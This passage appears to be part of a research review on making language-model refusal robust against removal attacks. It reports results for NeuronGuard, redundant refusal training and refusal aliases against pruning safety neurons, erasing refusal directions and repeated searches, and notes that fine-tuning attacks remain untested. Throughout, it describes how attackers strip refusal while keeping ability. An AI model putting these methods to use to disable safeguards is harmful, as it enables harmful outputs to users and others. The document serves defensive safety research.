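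Much of NeuronGuard's protection seems to depend on combining switched-off neurons during training with a term that keeps the two sets of predictions close. After neuron removal, harmful compliance was 71% with refusal training without switching off neurons, 78% when training switched them off but omitted the term, and 4% with the complete method.

Gao and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. If a layer has s safety neurons and an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability a, the chance of exploiting at least one is

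1 − (1 − a)^s

With 20 neurons and a = 0.1, the chance is 88%. If training covers half of the neurons, the proof counts only the other ten, and the chance falls to 65%. But the proof assumes the attacker can't reach the covered neurons, even though the released model uses them again. It also assumes that failures are independent. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

### When removing refusal costs ability

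Coalson and Hong also removed neurons from their models, which they had trained to withstand only the removal of directions. Like Wei and colleagues, they removed only parts that ranked high for safety but not for usefulness. They tried 144 combinations of cutoffs for the two rankings.

Three of the four original models stopped refusing at least 85% of harmful requests while their general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After the training, reaching that level lowered accuracy by about 19%. The original Llama-3-8B stopped refusing 88% of requests after a 13% drop in accuracy, while the trained version stopped refusing only 78% after a drop of nearly 25%. The percentages of requests no longer refused count any reply without a stock refusal phrase, so the share of usable harmful answers is probably lower after such large accuracy losses.

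Someone who strips refusal from a model usually wants to keep its other abilities, so they may remove only the neurons that matter for refusal and little else. Suppose 100 neurons rank high for safety and 100 for usefulness. If 30 are in both groups, this procedure removes the other 70 safety neurons. If 90 are in both, it removes only ten, and refusal may survive. To remove more, the attacker has to take neurons that the model needs for ordinary work. Entangling refusal with other abilities therefore makes it harder to remove refusal without making the model less useful.

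The results don't prove that the training entangled refusal with ability. Refusal might occupy more neurons, so an attacker has to remove more of them, and removing many neurons of any kind does some harm. Removing the same number of random neurons would distinguish these explanations. If this lowers accuracy much less than removing the attacker's chosen neurons, refusal and ability share neurons, but if the drops are similar, refusal is only more widely spread.

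Either way, the protection lasts only until the damage is repaired. In Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments, further training repaired models whose weights had all been deliberately damaged. An attacker who removed refusal could likewise try to restore the lost abilities through further training, but this would take data and computation, unlike erasing one direction.

### Repeating the search

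An attacker can also copy the defender's method by finding the parts that matter, removing them, and searching again in the rest. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's search already does this by ranking the remaining neurons again after each removal. They extended it from five rounds to 15, removing 15% of the eligible neurons in total.

| Model | Original, 5 rounds | Trained, 5 rounds | Trained, 10 rounds | Trained, 15 rounds |
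|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The score uses the most harmful reply to each request from any round so far, so it can't fall. In three models, the last five rounds added at most 0.01, which means almost no new successes. Only Qwen3-4B's score was still rising steadily. The scores don't show why the attack stalled in the other three. Those models may still have been refusing, or they may have become too damaged to give useful answers, and the score counts both as harmless.

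NeuronGuard was tested against five rounds of a similar attack, with new classifiers trained after each removal. Harmful compliance reached 9%, compared with 83% for the undefended model. Compliance reached 5% with a search that could also detect combinations of neurons.

It is unknown how many rounds of erasing directions an attacker would need. Coalson and Hong erased the ten training directions together and new directions one at a time. A harder test would be to erase all ten, search for an eleventh, and continue. The 17% result from erasing one new direction in Llama-3-8B suggests such a search might make some progress.

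Another defense is designed to make the search fail without adding backups. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edits a model's weights so that harmful requests produce random vectors in place of the usual refusal signal, then corrects later parts so that they respond as before. When Truong recomputed the refusal direction and erased it, Gemma-2-9B's refusal score fell from 7.2 to −1.3, compared with 7.1 to −16.0 without the defense. The edit also lowered the model's score on arithmetic problems from 56% to 34%. Both the protection and the loss in arithmetic accuracy were much smaller in Llama-3-8B. Anyone who already has the unedited weights can ignore the defense, so developers would have to apply it before they first release the model.

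### Fine-tuning remains untested

Fine-tuning can undo refusal without any search for the parts responsible. Xie and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of their study, as do Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, while Coalson and Hong tested prompts, forced openings and removals. NeuronGuard comes closest to testing this, because its models still refused after learning ordinary tasks. But its safety loss was active throughout that training, and it would not be active if a user fine-tuned the released model.

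Backup routes to refusal may help less against fine-tuning than against removal. Erasing a direction disables one route and leaves the others intact. Fine-tuning on harmful answers penalizes whatever makes a refusal more likely, so it can weaken every active route at once. Weakening several routes may still take more steps than weakening one. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning an original model and a redundantly trained one on the same data and counting the steps until each stops refusing.
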